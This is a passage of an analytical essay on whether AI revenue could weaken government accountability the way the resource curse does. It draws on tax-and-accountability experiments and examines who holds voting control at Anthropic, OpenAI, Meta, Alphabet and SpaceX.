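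Private ownership does not always lead to better government either. Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc found that state ownership helped countries turn natural resources into development, particularly where policies and institutions were already strong. Wegenast, Khanna and Schneider (2018) cite evidence that governments repress people more around oil fields where international companies operate. Kaire found that about half of the dictatorships he studied became more repressive after opening up their economies. He thinks leaders cracked down on outsiders to reassure party officials and officers, who feared losing influence to a new business class.

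Jones Luong and Weinthal were mainly explaining how governments tax and spend, which is the most important limit on what their work can show about accountability. Russia improved its tax system while it became less democratic. Private AI developers and a government could likewise negotiate clear, stable taxes without giving workers, customers or voters any more influence over the developers. Independent courts would make it harder for a government to seize a developer's assets the way Russia seized those of Yukos. This would protect the developer's owners from a vindictive president but also leave them freer to resist an elected government.

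### How *The Intelligence Curse* simplifies the resource curse

Some critics say *The Intelligence Curse* relies on an oversimplified account of resource wealth. They argue that contrasting Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo proves little because the countries differ in so many other ways. The histories of the Gulf states provide some support for this objection.

Drago and Laine predict that governments will stop investing in people whose work they no longer need. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE hardly need their citizens' work to produce oil, yet they provide free health care, free education through university and generous help with housing. Beblawi judged public services in the Arab oil states usually adequate and sometimes excellent. With few citizens and a lot of oil, these governments can easily afford to buy loyalty. The Gulf is therefore better evidence that people can be comfortable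 without much say than that governments will neglect them.

The Gulf's labor market also resembles the one Drago and Laine fear. Foreigners without a vote do most of the private-sector work, so companies have little need to employ citizens. AI could put citizens elsewhere in a similar position, but their governments would also have to choose to support them. Foreign workers can at least refuse to work, though often at great personal risk.

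Specialists also disagree about what makes resource wealth harmful. Okruhlik emphasizes how rulers spend the money, Dunning emphasizes inequality, and Jones Luong and Weinthal emphasize ownership. Ahmadov, who did eighteen months of fieldwork in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and oil-poor Kyrgyzstan, theorizes that oil's political effect depends on other conditions. Terry Lynn Karl's work is a standard source for the claim that oil revenue distorts a country's institutions, but Dunning also credits Karl with the best-known statement of the argument that oil promoted democracy in Venezuela.

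Drago and Laine can accept much of this, since they agree that laws and culture can counteract bad incentives. But if the resource curse depends on so many conditions, we could not predict how a government will treat its citizens from its growing AI income alone.

### How AI income differs from oil income

The comparison between oil and AI is considerably weakened by differences in ownership, since an oil state receives most of its rent directly, while a government receives AI profits only through taxes or shares it owns. The comparison works better in countries where the government directs AI companies. Kaire notes that China has promoted AI companies that follow Xi Jinping's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. This could give Xi a new group of wealthy allies who depend on him.

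AI capital is also more mobile than oil. A government could raise its demands once a developer had finished a data center, as it can once an oil company has drilled a well. But chips need replacing after a few years, while an oil field can produce for decades, so the developer soon has another chance to invest elsewhere. This difference weakens the comparison with oil, but it also makes private developers harder to hold accountable than oil companies that have already drilled.

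AI developers' need for customers also weakens the comparison. Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, who have no vote in the exporting country and can seldom stop using oil quickly. AI developers sell to people and businesses at home as well as abroad, and many of them can switch to a competitor. The comparison would be stronger if one developer had no serious rivals, or if developers came to rely on a few government contracts.

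The comparison with the oil industry's small workforce is stronger, because an AI developer can also earn a great deal of money with relatively few employees, although for now it must compete for scarce researchers. The larger difference is that AI could compete with people in most industries at once. Oil doesn't replace workers such as programmers and accountants, so an oil state's citizens can still be useful in other industries. If AI does compete this widely, the oil analogy understates how much leverage workers could lose.

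Another reason to doubt the analogy with resource states is that governments would collect the money differently. A government with its own oil company needs few tax inspectors and little cooperation from the public. But taxing private AI developers requires laws, auditors and courts that can settle disputes, and citizens can use some of these institutions to hold the developers accountable. The analogy is somewhat stronger if a few developers end up paying most of the taxes.

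Most leading AI developers are based in countries that had strong institutions before AI. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada became economic powers partly through resource income and stayed democratic throughout. Karl also made an exception for countries that had built capable states before depending on a resource. The analogy is therefore much weaker for the United States than for a country with weak courts and state-owned data centers.

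Even strong institutions do not guarantee accountability. Kuwait had a parliament that regularly challenged ministers, and Venezuela had decades of competitive elections, but rulers with access to oil money dismantled both. A US president has no comparable source of money and would need Congress to approve a tax on AI profits. That check would be weaker if the president could take shares in AI developers, or demand payments from them, without Congress's consent.

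## Experiments on taxes, windfalls and citizens' demands

Beblawi thought that people who pay virtually no taxes demand less of their government. Country histories can't isolate the effect of taxes, because oil states also differ from other countries in many ways besides taxation. Researchers have therefore run experiments that randomly assign people to pay a tax, or to hear that taxes fund the government.

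### A simulated tax in Indonesia

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) reports one of the first of these experiments, which the political scientist Laura Paler ran in Blora, a poor farming district in Indonesia. Blora gets most of its revenue from the central government and expected more from an oil and gas field. Paler's dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), gives the details.

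In 2010, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages and paid them for their time. Half earned 10,000 rupiah, about $1 or half a day's farm wage. The others earned 14,000, but the canvasser then took 4,000 as a simulated tax, so everyone kept the same amount. The canvasser also laid out 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's income per person. In the tax group, 4,000 of this came from taxes, while in the windfall group, 8,000 came from central transfers, oil and other windfalls.

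Half of each group then learned how the district had spent its budget. About 30% had gone to programs and services for citizens, although people had guessed about 55%. Finally, everyone got a postcard for telling the district government either that they were satisfied or that it should do better. To return it, they had to walk to a mailbox, which took about ten minutes on average.

| | Windfall group | Tax group |
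|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about the district's budget | 76% | 81% |
| Returned the postcard | 79% | 78% |
| Net criticism, without spending information | 71% | 77% |
| Net criticism, with spending information | 78% | 75% |
| Said the budget belongs to citizens | 77% | 80% |
| Said people have power over the district government | 78% | 76% |

Net criticism is the share of participants who returned a critical postcard minus the share who returned a satisfied one.

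The tax made people more curious about the budget but no more likely to send in a postcard. It made the postcards more critical only among people who had not heard how the district spent its money. Across the whole sample, the difference in net criticism was about one point, which could easily be due to chance. A later team reran the analysis with Paler's data and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications.

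Information affected opinions much more than the tax did. It raised dissatisfaction with the district's budget management by about 34 points, and people who had paid no tax were as dissatisfied as those who had.

Paler found little sign that the tax felt like a personal loss. The biggest change was in people's beliefs about where the budget came from. The tax group thought 38% came from taxpayers, while the windfall group thought 10% did. Believing that citizens fund the government may therefore have mattered more than handing over 4,000 rupiah, but the experiment changed both at once and cannot fully separate their effects.

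### Punishment games in Uganda

Lucy Martin, another political scientist, thinks the personal loss is what matters. For *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin, 2016), she recruited 371 people in Kampala, Uganda's capital, to play two versions of a game:

1. In the tax version, a citizen received 1,000 shillings (about 40 US cents) and paid 500 in tax. The organizers doubled the tax and gave the resulting 1,000 to a leader.
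2. In the grant version, the citizen received 500 and paid nothing, and the organizers gave the leader 1,000.
3. In both versions, the leader divided the 1,000 between himself and the citizen.
4. The citizen could then pay 100 to make the leader lose 400.

Nobody received the fine, and players had a new partner in each round, so citizens never made money by punishing a leader. On average, citizens punished leaders who gave them less than 408 shillings in the grant version and less than about 460 in the tax version, a threshold 13% higher. Among wage-earning men aged 20 or over, the group with the most experience of taxes, the threshold was 30% higher in the tax version, at 470 shillings compared with 362. The tax had almost no effect among teenagers.

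Martin's explanation is loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they would enjoy a gain of the same size. Suppose a leader has 1,000 shillings that he can give to a citizen, and she counts each shilling below her original wage double. She punishes him if she feels more than 600 worse off than if he had given her everything. Without the tax, she punishes him for giving her less than 400. If she has first paid a tax of 500, a payment of 450 leaves her 50 below her wage, while the full 1,000 would have left her 500 above it. She feels this difference as 500 + (2 × 50) = 600, so she now punishes him for giving her less than 450.

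Another explanation is that people hold leaders to a higher standard when leaders spend tax money, whoever paid it. Martin tested this in games with 649 people, in which an untaxed observer decided whether to punish the leader. Taxing the citizen changed the observer's threshold by only 3 shillings, which supports the loss aversion explanation instead. But observers, who had nothing to gain, still paid to punish leaders who gave the citizen less than about 390 shillings. Most of the willingness to punish therefore didn't depend on paying tax.

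The order of the games also mattered. Players who started with the tax version demanded almost as much when they moved on to the grant version. People who had paid taxes for decades might likewise keep their expectations of government for a while after they stopped paying. But the sessions took only three hours, so they cannot show how long those expectations would last.

The games measured how much money people wanted for themselves, so Martin also ran a survey about corruption in nine Ugandan districts. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary officials accused of embezzlement and chose which one they would rather see punished. They chose officials accused of stealing taxes 62% of the time and those accused of stealing foreign aid 42% of the time. The gap is larger than in the games, but it cost respondents no money to punish an imaginary official.

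### A first property tax in the Democratic Republic of Congo

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studies a 2016 property tax campaign in Kananga, a Congolese city of about a million people. The provincial government sent tax collectors from door to door, choosing at random which neighborhoods they would visit first. The collectors registered each property, wrote a tax number on the wall and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. The share who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

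Weigel then surveyed 2,913 property owners in 356 neighborhoods. They could submit an evaluation of the provincial government, and about two-thirds of them were also invited to a town hall meeting with officials. On average eight months after the collectors' visits, owners in taxed neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to take part in at least one of these ways, an increase of 31%. Fares and lost time cost the average participant about a day's household income.

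Registered owners who paid were no more likely to take part than those who didn't. This counts against loss aversion as the explanation in Kananga, but payment wasn't randomly assigned, so the comparison is less reliable than the main result. Weigel thinks bargaining, as in Bates and Lien's model, fits the evidence best. In most comments at the meetings, people asked for better public services or more say in politics in exchange for paying tax in future. The campaign also convinced people that the government was more capable of collecting taxes, which may have made trying to influence the government seem more worthwhile.

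This kind of bargaining works only if people can refuse to pay. In Kananga most people didn't pay, and the government rarely punished them. In rich countries, employers usually deduct income tax from wages, so few workers could withhold it in protest. If AI took their jobs, they would lose less leverage than the Kananga result might suggest, because they have little now.

This was also the first time most people in Kananga had been asked to pay such a tax. ICTD, a tax research center, points out that participation might fall again as people get used to collectors.

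### Whose money people think it is

Experiments in Ghana and Uganda cast doubt on the idea that taxes lead citizens to demand more accountability than other government revenue does. In *Taxation without Representation*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues gave large, representative groups of people the chance to sign petitions and donate money for closer monitoring of government spending. About half were willing, and they were no more willing when the revenue came from taxes than when it came from oil or foreign aid. The researchers also found no evidence that aid leads people to demand more accountability than oil does.

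*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, by the same team, offers two possible reasons. Shoppers may not notice value-added tax because it is included in prices. Ghanaians and Ugandans may also feel that all public money belongs to them, whatever its source.

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues developed the second idea in *Owning It*. They ran games in both countries and an experiment within a nationally representative survey in Uganda. People who felt more ownership of public money demanded more from those who spent it. The source of the money can still matter, because paying a tax is one way people come to feel they own it. This would reconcile Martin's games with the finding that oil and taxes can prompt equal demands.

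People may feel little ownership of public money raised through taxes they don't notice. In games in Uganda, de la Cuesta and Martin (2020) found that hidden indirect taxes gave players little sense of ownership and made them less willing to punish leaders who shared little with them. If AI replaced many people's wages with government payments, they would still pay sales taxes when they spent the money, but might not think of themselves as taxpayers.

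It could be harder to create a sense of ownership over a windfall than over taxes. Alvarado (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining. With budget size held constant, people's sense of ownership was easier to change for local taxes than for mining fees. People who knew little about the taxes they paid also felt less ownership of them. A government that taxed AI developers could tell citizens the money was theirs, perhaps by paying them a dividend, but the Peruvian result suggests that an announcement alone might not persuade them.

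### Larger transfers to Brazilian towns

Citizens' demands matter only if officials respond to them, and none of these experiments tested whether they did. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini, Perotti and Tabellini, 2013) studied the officials, using data from Brazilian towns. It relied on a rule that makes federal transfers to a town jump when its population passes certain thresholds.

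Suppose one threshold is 10,000 people. A town of 10,050 then gets much more money than a town of 9,950, although they are probably alike in most other ways. If towns just above the threshold have more corruption on average than towns just below it, the extra money is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It would fail if ambitious or dishonest mayors could inflate their population counts to qualify for more money.

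*FPM Constitutional Transfers* (Alves 2020) reports that the study sampled 1,202 municipalities. Larger transfers led to corruption, less educated candidates and the re-election of incumbents, as Ross's review described. Todesco's article on an earlier version of the study adds that incumbents benefited even when they took more money for themselves.

Brollo and colleagues explain these results with a model of politicians' careers. As Paler describes it, a mayor with a larger budget can steal more and still please poorly informed voters. Accountability can therefore weaken even if voters' standards stay the same, because voters may re-elect a mayor who built a new clinic without knowing that the budget would have paid for two.

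The study compares large transfers with small ones, not with taxes. A town that raised the same extra money by taxing its residents might also have become more corrupt, unless the residents watched it more closely. Larger windfalls also don't always hurt citizens. Paler used a similar design to study aid to 212 villages in Aceh, an Indonesian region recovering from civil war. Former fighters were more likely to take the aid where they were strong and on bad terms with civilians, but larger grants did not leave civilians in those villages with fewer benefits.

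If a national government collected large sums from a few AI developers and voters didn't know how much, they would have the same difficulty. Paler's results suggest that publishing how the government spent the money would help, since people who had paid no tax reacted to the information as strongly as people who had.

### From small taxes to AI revenue

The experiments support different explanations of why taxes make people demand more of government, and AI's effect on those demands depends on which explanation is right. If it is loss aversion, people who lose their wages to AI would become less demanding, because the government would no longer be spending money they had earned. If it is bargaining, they could no longer threaten to withhold taxes. If it is a sense of ownership, the outcome would depend on whether they thought of AI revenue as theirs.

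In every case, the effect of the tax was modest compared with what people demanded without it. Three-quarters of the windfall group in Blora wanted to know more about the budget, and about half the participants in Ghana and Uganda were willing to act over oil or aid. Kuwaitis, who pay almost no tax, also demanded a great deal from their ministers. People are therefore unlikely to stop making demands just because AI developers have replaced them as the government's main source of revenue.

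The sums in these studies were tiny, however, and an income tax that takes a quarter of someone's salary might matter much more. The experiments also added a tax, whereas AI would remove one that people had paid for years. Uganda offers a rough parallel. Until 2006, all adult men there had to pay the graduated tax and could go to jail if they didn't. Martin reports that local observers commonly believe people became less engaged with the government after it abolished the tax. But other things changed in Uganda too, so this is only suggestive.

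Uganda's government abolished the tax after the opposition made it a rallying point. Rulers can therefore respond to angry taxpayers by giving up the tax instead of governing better. A government with plenty of AI revenue could afford this more easily than Uganda.

None of these studies tested demands on companies. Loss aversion might make a paying subscriber quicker than a free user to punish an AI developer, but a subscriber, unlike a taxpayer, can also cancel.

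### When people believe AI replaces workers

Fear of losing work to AI might affect people's politics long before AI changes how governments raise money. The main evidence comes from *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, which combines a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries with two experiments. Europeans were more likely to think AI destroys jobs than creates them. Those who thought it destroys jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology and social background.

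According to Labroots (2026), the European survey took place in April and May 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. The survey also can't show whether pessimism about new technology leads people to distrust their government, since people who already distrust it may be more pessimistic about new technology.

In experiments in the United States and Britain, researchers presented AI to some participants as replacing workers and to others as creating work. The first group expressed significantly less trust in democratic institutions and was less willing to engage politically with future AI developments, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. An earlier version of the study had one American experiment with 400 people. ScienceBlog reports that the American experiment in the final version had 1,200 participants,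 and it calls the effect very large.

The experiments compared a pessimistic message with an optimistic one, so part of the difference could come from the optimistic message raising trust. Participants answered soon after reading about AI, and such effects may fade. The experiments did not track whether participants later voted, protested or wrote to a legislator.

If the effect lasts, it would weaken accountability in a way the tax experiments don't measure. People would participate less in decisions about AI because they had lost faith in politics, even while they had jobs, paid taxes and could vote.

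However, worry about jobs has not made AI a strongly divisive political issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) started from this observation in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. When parties are not divided over an issue, voters have little chance to choose between them on it, so voters who want stricter control of AI developers may have trouble expressing that at an election.

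## Who holds the votes at AI developers

At the leading AI developers, a founder, a small group or a nonprofit can usually choose most or all of the directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Voters who cannot find a party that shares their view of AI may therefore be unable to rely on shareholders to restrain developers instead. The second premise of the argument is that a few people own or control AI capital. Company charters and securities filings support the claim about control much better than the claim about ownership.

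### Shares with unequal votes

Founders usually keep control through multi-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only a little over 9% of the shares to hold a majority of the votes.

Multi-class share structures have become much more common in the United States. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. Large investors have objected for years, but many of the companies they most want to own have multi-class stock, and a founder with plenty of willing investors can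 offer them poor voting rights.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with an unusually complicated structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed beforehand with the US securities regulator, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
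| F (one share) | A company that belongs to seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects three of the seven directors. The founders can win it even if every other shareholder opposes them, and the filing warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote".

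New share sales will not weaken the majority held by Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Class F keeps 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Class A holders just divide their 49.9% among more shares. At a company where the founder holds ten-vote shares instead, each new share that the public buys slightly reduces the founder's percentage of the votes.

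Anthropic's founders hold a much smaller share of its equity than of its votes. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, which is roughly 1.4% of the company, or 10% for all seven. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2% of the company, but Class F would still give them a majority of the general vote.

In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve special voting rights for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. People who bought shares in November had to accept the voting structure as it was.

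### If the founders disagree or leave

The seven founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. A majority of them decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the decision falls to the shareholders whom the founders would normally outvote. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three on a shareholder resolution, and 60% of the Class A votes support it. The Class F votes then also divide 60 to 40, and the resolution passes.

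Founder departures would at first concentrate control further. If only three founders remained, two could decide the Class F vote. The share disappears once the number of founders has been below three for 90 days. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that the founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the IPO, but mentions no requirement that they do so.

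Without Class F, ordinary shareholders would decide the general vote, but they still could not replace the board quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors would then divide into three groups of similar size and serve staggered three-year terms. Companies once used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace every director at one meeting. The trust would also continue to choose most of the board.

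### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic did not think this status was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the trust in 2023, argues that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the harm it causes. Although directors may consider the public's interests, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them.

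Anthropic tried to create a shareholder with different interests by setting up its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Its power over the board grew in stages, starting with one director. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information.

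The trustees come close to what Bovens requires of a forum, because they can question the company, judge its answers, and replace directors who supported a bad decision. But they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the launch of a model mainly through the directors they choose.

They have a more direct role in at least one case. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company has adequately assessed a model's risks. But the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to dangers that other developers already create. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because developers racing one another could all make that claim.

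It is less clear who the trustees answer to. Anthropic's board chose the first ones, and the trustees now choose their own successors after notifying a committee of the board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

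In October 2026, the four serving trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the trust's first trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September.

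Shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, but few could meet the conditions. An investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and the trust's own. At the public offering price of $83 a share, 10% of the Class A shares would have cost very roughly $90 billion. The company, the founders' company and the trustees have separate rights to enforce the agreement. Members of the public have no such right, although the trust exists partly for their benefit.

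Shareholders can also abolish the trust, but only if 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to do so. If the threshold counts every share, not just the votes cast, it would be extremely hard to reach because many small investors never vote.

### Removing a director and the employee vote

The trust has a majority on paper, since it elects four of the seven directors. But one of the four is a "designated" director, whom the trust cannot always choose or dismiss alone:

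1. The trust picks a new designated director, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct.
2. The board's nominating committee can accept the decision, or reject it and refer the matter to the employees.
3. If the employees side with the committee, the trust loses.

The designated director could therefore decide a dispute between the trust and the founders. Suppose the trustees and their other three directors want to delay a dangerous model, but the designated director sides with the three directors the founders elect, who want to launch it. The launch would go ahead by four votes to three. The trustees could try to replace the designated director, but the nominating committee could object, and the employees would then decide. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors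 for that job, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. The trust can also win the seat if the employees support it. The vote gives Anthropic's staff an unusual formal power over who runs an AI developer, which they can use without striking or resigning.

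This power has two weaknesses as a check on management. Employees who own shares gain financially from fast growth, so they may side with executives who want to launch. Employees also presumably lose their vote when they leave, whereas citizens keep theirs when they lose their jobs. If AI let Anthropic operate with a tenth of its staff, only the employees management chose to keep would still have a vote.

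The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted the directors in October and found that the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and an investor, so the empty seat left the trust's directors as half of a six-person board rather than a majority. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

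loops also complained that Anthropic had never published the trust agreement. The company filed it with the regulator later that month. Plans to sell shares to the public thus led to the release of a document that Anthropic could otherwise have kept private, even though the new shareholders got very little voting power.

### Investors with money but no votes

Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than its founders do. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, all in Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public offering.

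These companies also have another kind of leverage, because Anthropic needs their chips, computing power and financing. Their contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on promised money and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner notes that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

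A revenue target could affect a safety decision even if no one made a threat. If delaying a model meant missing the target, Anthropic might lose financing just when it was losing sales. The trust prevents impatient investors from voting directors out, but the company would still be bound by its contracts.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg has 60.6% of the votes at Meta but only about 13% of the shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect and remove the entire board, and Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust to stop him.

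Meta plans to introduce shares without votes. If it sold one-vote shares instead, it could increase the total number of votes by about 21% before Zuckerberg's share of the votes fell to half, assuming he kept all his stock. Non-voting shares would remove that limit, so Meta could raise as much money for AI as investors would provide without risking his control.

Pension funds have challenged Meta in the Delaware courts. Some reports mention a hearing in January and others a trial in April. Both may be correct, since a court can hear preliminary requests months before a trial. In 2017 Meta, then called Facebook, dropped an earlier plan for non-voting shares days before a shareholder lawsuit was due to go to trial. Courts can therefore restrain a founder whom other shareholders cannot outvote, although these cases concern the treatment of investors, not what the company builds.

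Alphabet, Google's parent company, has shares that carry ten votes, one vote or, since 2014, no votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes. Neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide the outcome if the two disagreed.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Before they merged in 2026, he had about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. SpaceX paid for xAI in new shares, so the merger changed those percentages. Musk has much more equity relative to his votes than Zuckerberg does, so he would bear more of the financial losses from his own mistakes.

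### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's controlling shareholder is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The foundation holds 26% of the equity, and Microsoft had about 27% after the restructuring. Although its stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's, the foundation can appoint and remove every director.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the restructuring and set conditions. OpenAI's agreement with California confirmed the foundation's power over the board. It also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to stop a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware required the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions.

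These terms are specific enough for state officials to enforce. If OpenAI broke them, an attorney general could question the company and go to court. Voters in both states elect their attorney general. No comparable official supervises the agreement between Anthropic and its trust.

Many people sit on the boards of both OpenAI's foundation and its business, which makes it harder for the foundation to judge the business independently. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano can observe the business's board but not vote.

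Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or another designated person decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee can intervene. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another officer usually make this decision. Directors at either company who wanted to stop a launch would generally have to overrule management while depending on it for much of their information.

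OpenAI's history shows how difficult it can be to use a legal power over a chief executive. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, as it had the right to do. He returned four days later, after most of the staff revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left. OpenAI needed its employees and investors more than it needed those directors. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety.

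### Money, votes and the board

The table compares each main holder's financial stake with its power. The figures for Amazon and Google exclude extra shares that Anthropic's underwriters could buy, which would slightly reduce both percentages if bought. Alphabet's figures are approximate.

| Developer | Holder | Economic share | Share of general votes | Power to remove directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
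| Anthropic | Seven founders | About 10% | 50.1%, plus their Class A votes | Three of seven |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Four of seven, with a check on one |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google | 14.6% and 13.4% | None | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | 60.6% | All |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly 12% | Just over 50% | All, if they agree |
| SpaceX, before the xAI merger | Elon Musk | About 42% | About 79% | All |
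| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Special right to choose the board | All |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | Not enough to choose the board | None |

The holder with the most control owns less than half the equity at each of these companies, so spreading ownership more widely would not by itself give the public more control over AI developers.

### Why founders might need protection

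Anthropic's main argument for its structure is that investors may push for speed when the public needs caution. Suppose the safety team wants another three months to test a model that customers are waiting for. The delay would reduce revenue immediately. It might also prevent an accident, but that benefit wouldn't appear in any financial report. Shareholders who could replace the directors might punish them for the lost sales.

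Founders with secure control can accept the loss from a delay, and so can trustees with no shares. If a delay cut Anthropic's value by $20 billion, its founders would lose about $2 billion, or $400 million after giving away 80% of their equity, but they would keep control in either case.

But if a reckless launch cost the company $20 billion, the founders would bear no more of the loss than they would for a cautious delay, and other shareholders could not remove them for it. Secure control makes it easier for founders to follow their own judgment, whether good or bad. Anthropic's trust could step in if it kept control of its four seats, but no one inside Meta could make Zuckerberg change course.

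Shareholder votes are a better check on waste and incompetence than on harm to outsiders. Investors have good reason to object to an accident that drives away customers or leads to expensive lawsuits, but less reason to object to a profitable product that harms people who cannot sue. When shareholders cannot punish a founder, the public therefore loses protection mainly against conduct that would also have hurt investors.

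Investors can still influence a developer that needs new money. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sales, but it has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure. If its revenue cannot cover this, it will have to borrow or sell more shares, and investors who have lost confidence could demand better terms or refuse. This leverage would fade if the company became profitable enough to finance itself. The shift of income to capital that the first premise predicts would thus free founders from relying on investors as well as workers.

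Shareholders can also sue under Delaware law, which allows investors with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation to claim that its directors failed to balance the interests they are supposed to consider. That stake is far smaller than the one needed to enforce Anthropic's trust. However, the law gives directors a lot of discretion, and people who own no shares cannot bring such a claim, even if the company has harmed them.

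### Do investors do worse without votes?

In Ritter's data, founder control does not appear to have hurt investors in the first three years after a company lists. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over that period, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

This does not prove that founder control improves a company. Founders with the most promising companies have the most bargaining power, so they are more likely to get investors to accept weak voting rights. Their companies might have done just as well with ordinary shares. Three years is also a short time to judge an arrangement that could last for decades.

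Research on older companies is less favorable. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found in 2010 that US companies with two classes of stock were worth more when insiders had a larger financial stake, and less when insiders had more of the votes. Masulis, Wang and Xie reported in 2009 that the more insiders' votes exceeded their financial stake, the more chief executives were paid and the worse their acquisitions were for shareholders. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that multi-class companies tend to start out valued more highly than similar single-class companies, but lose this advantage as they age.

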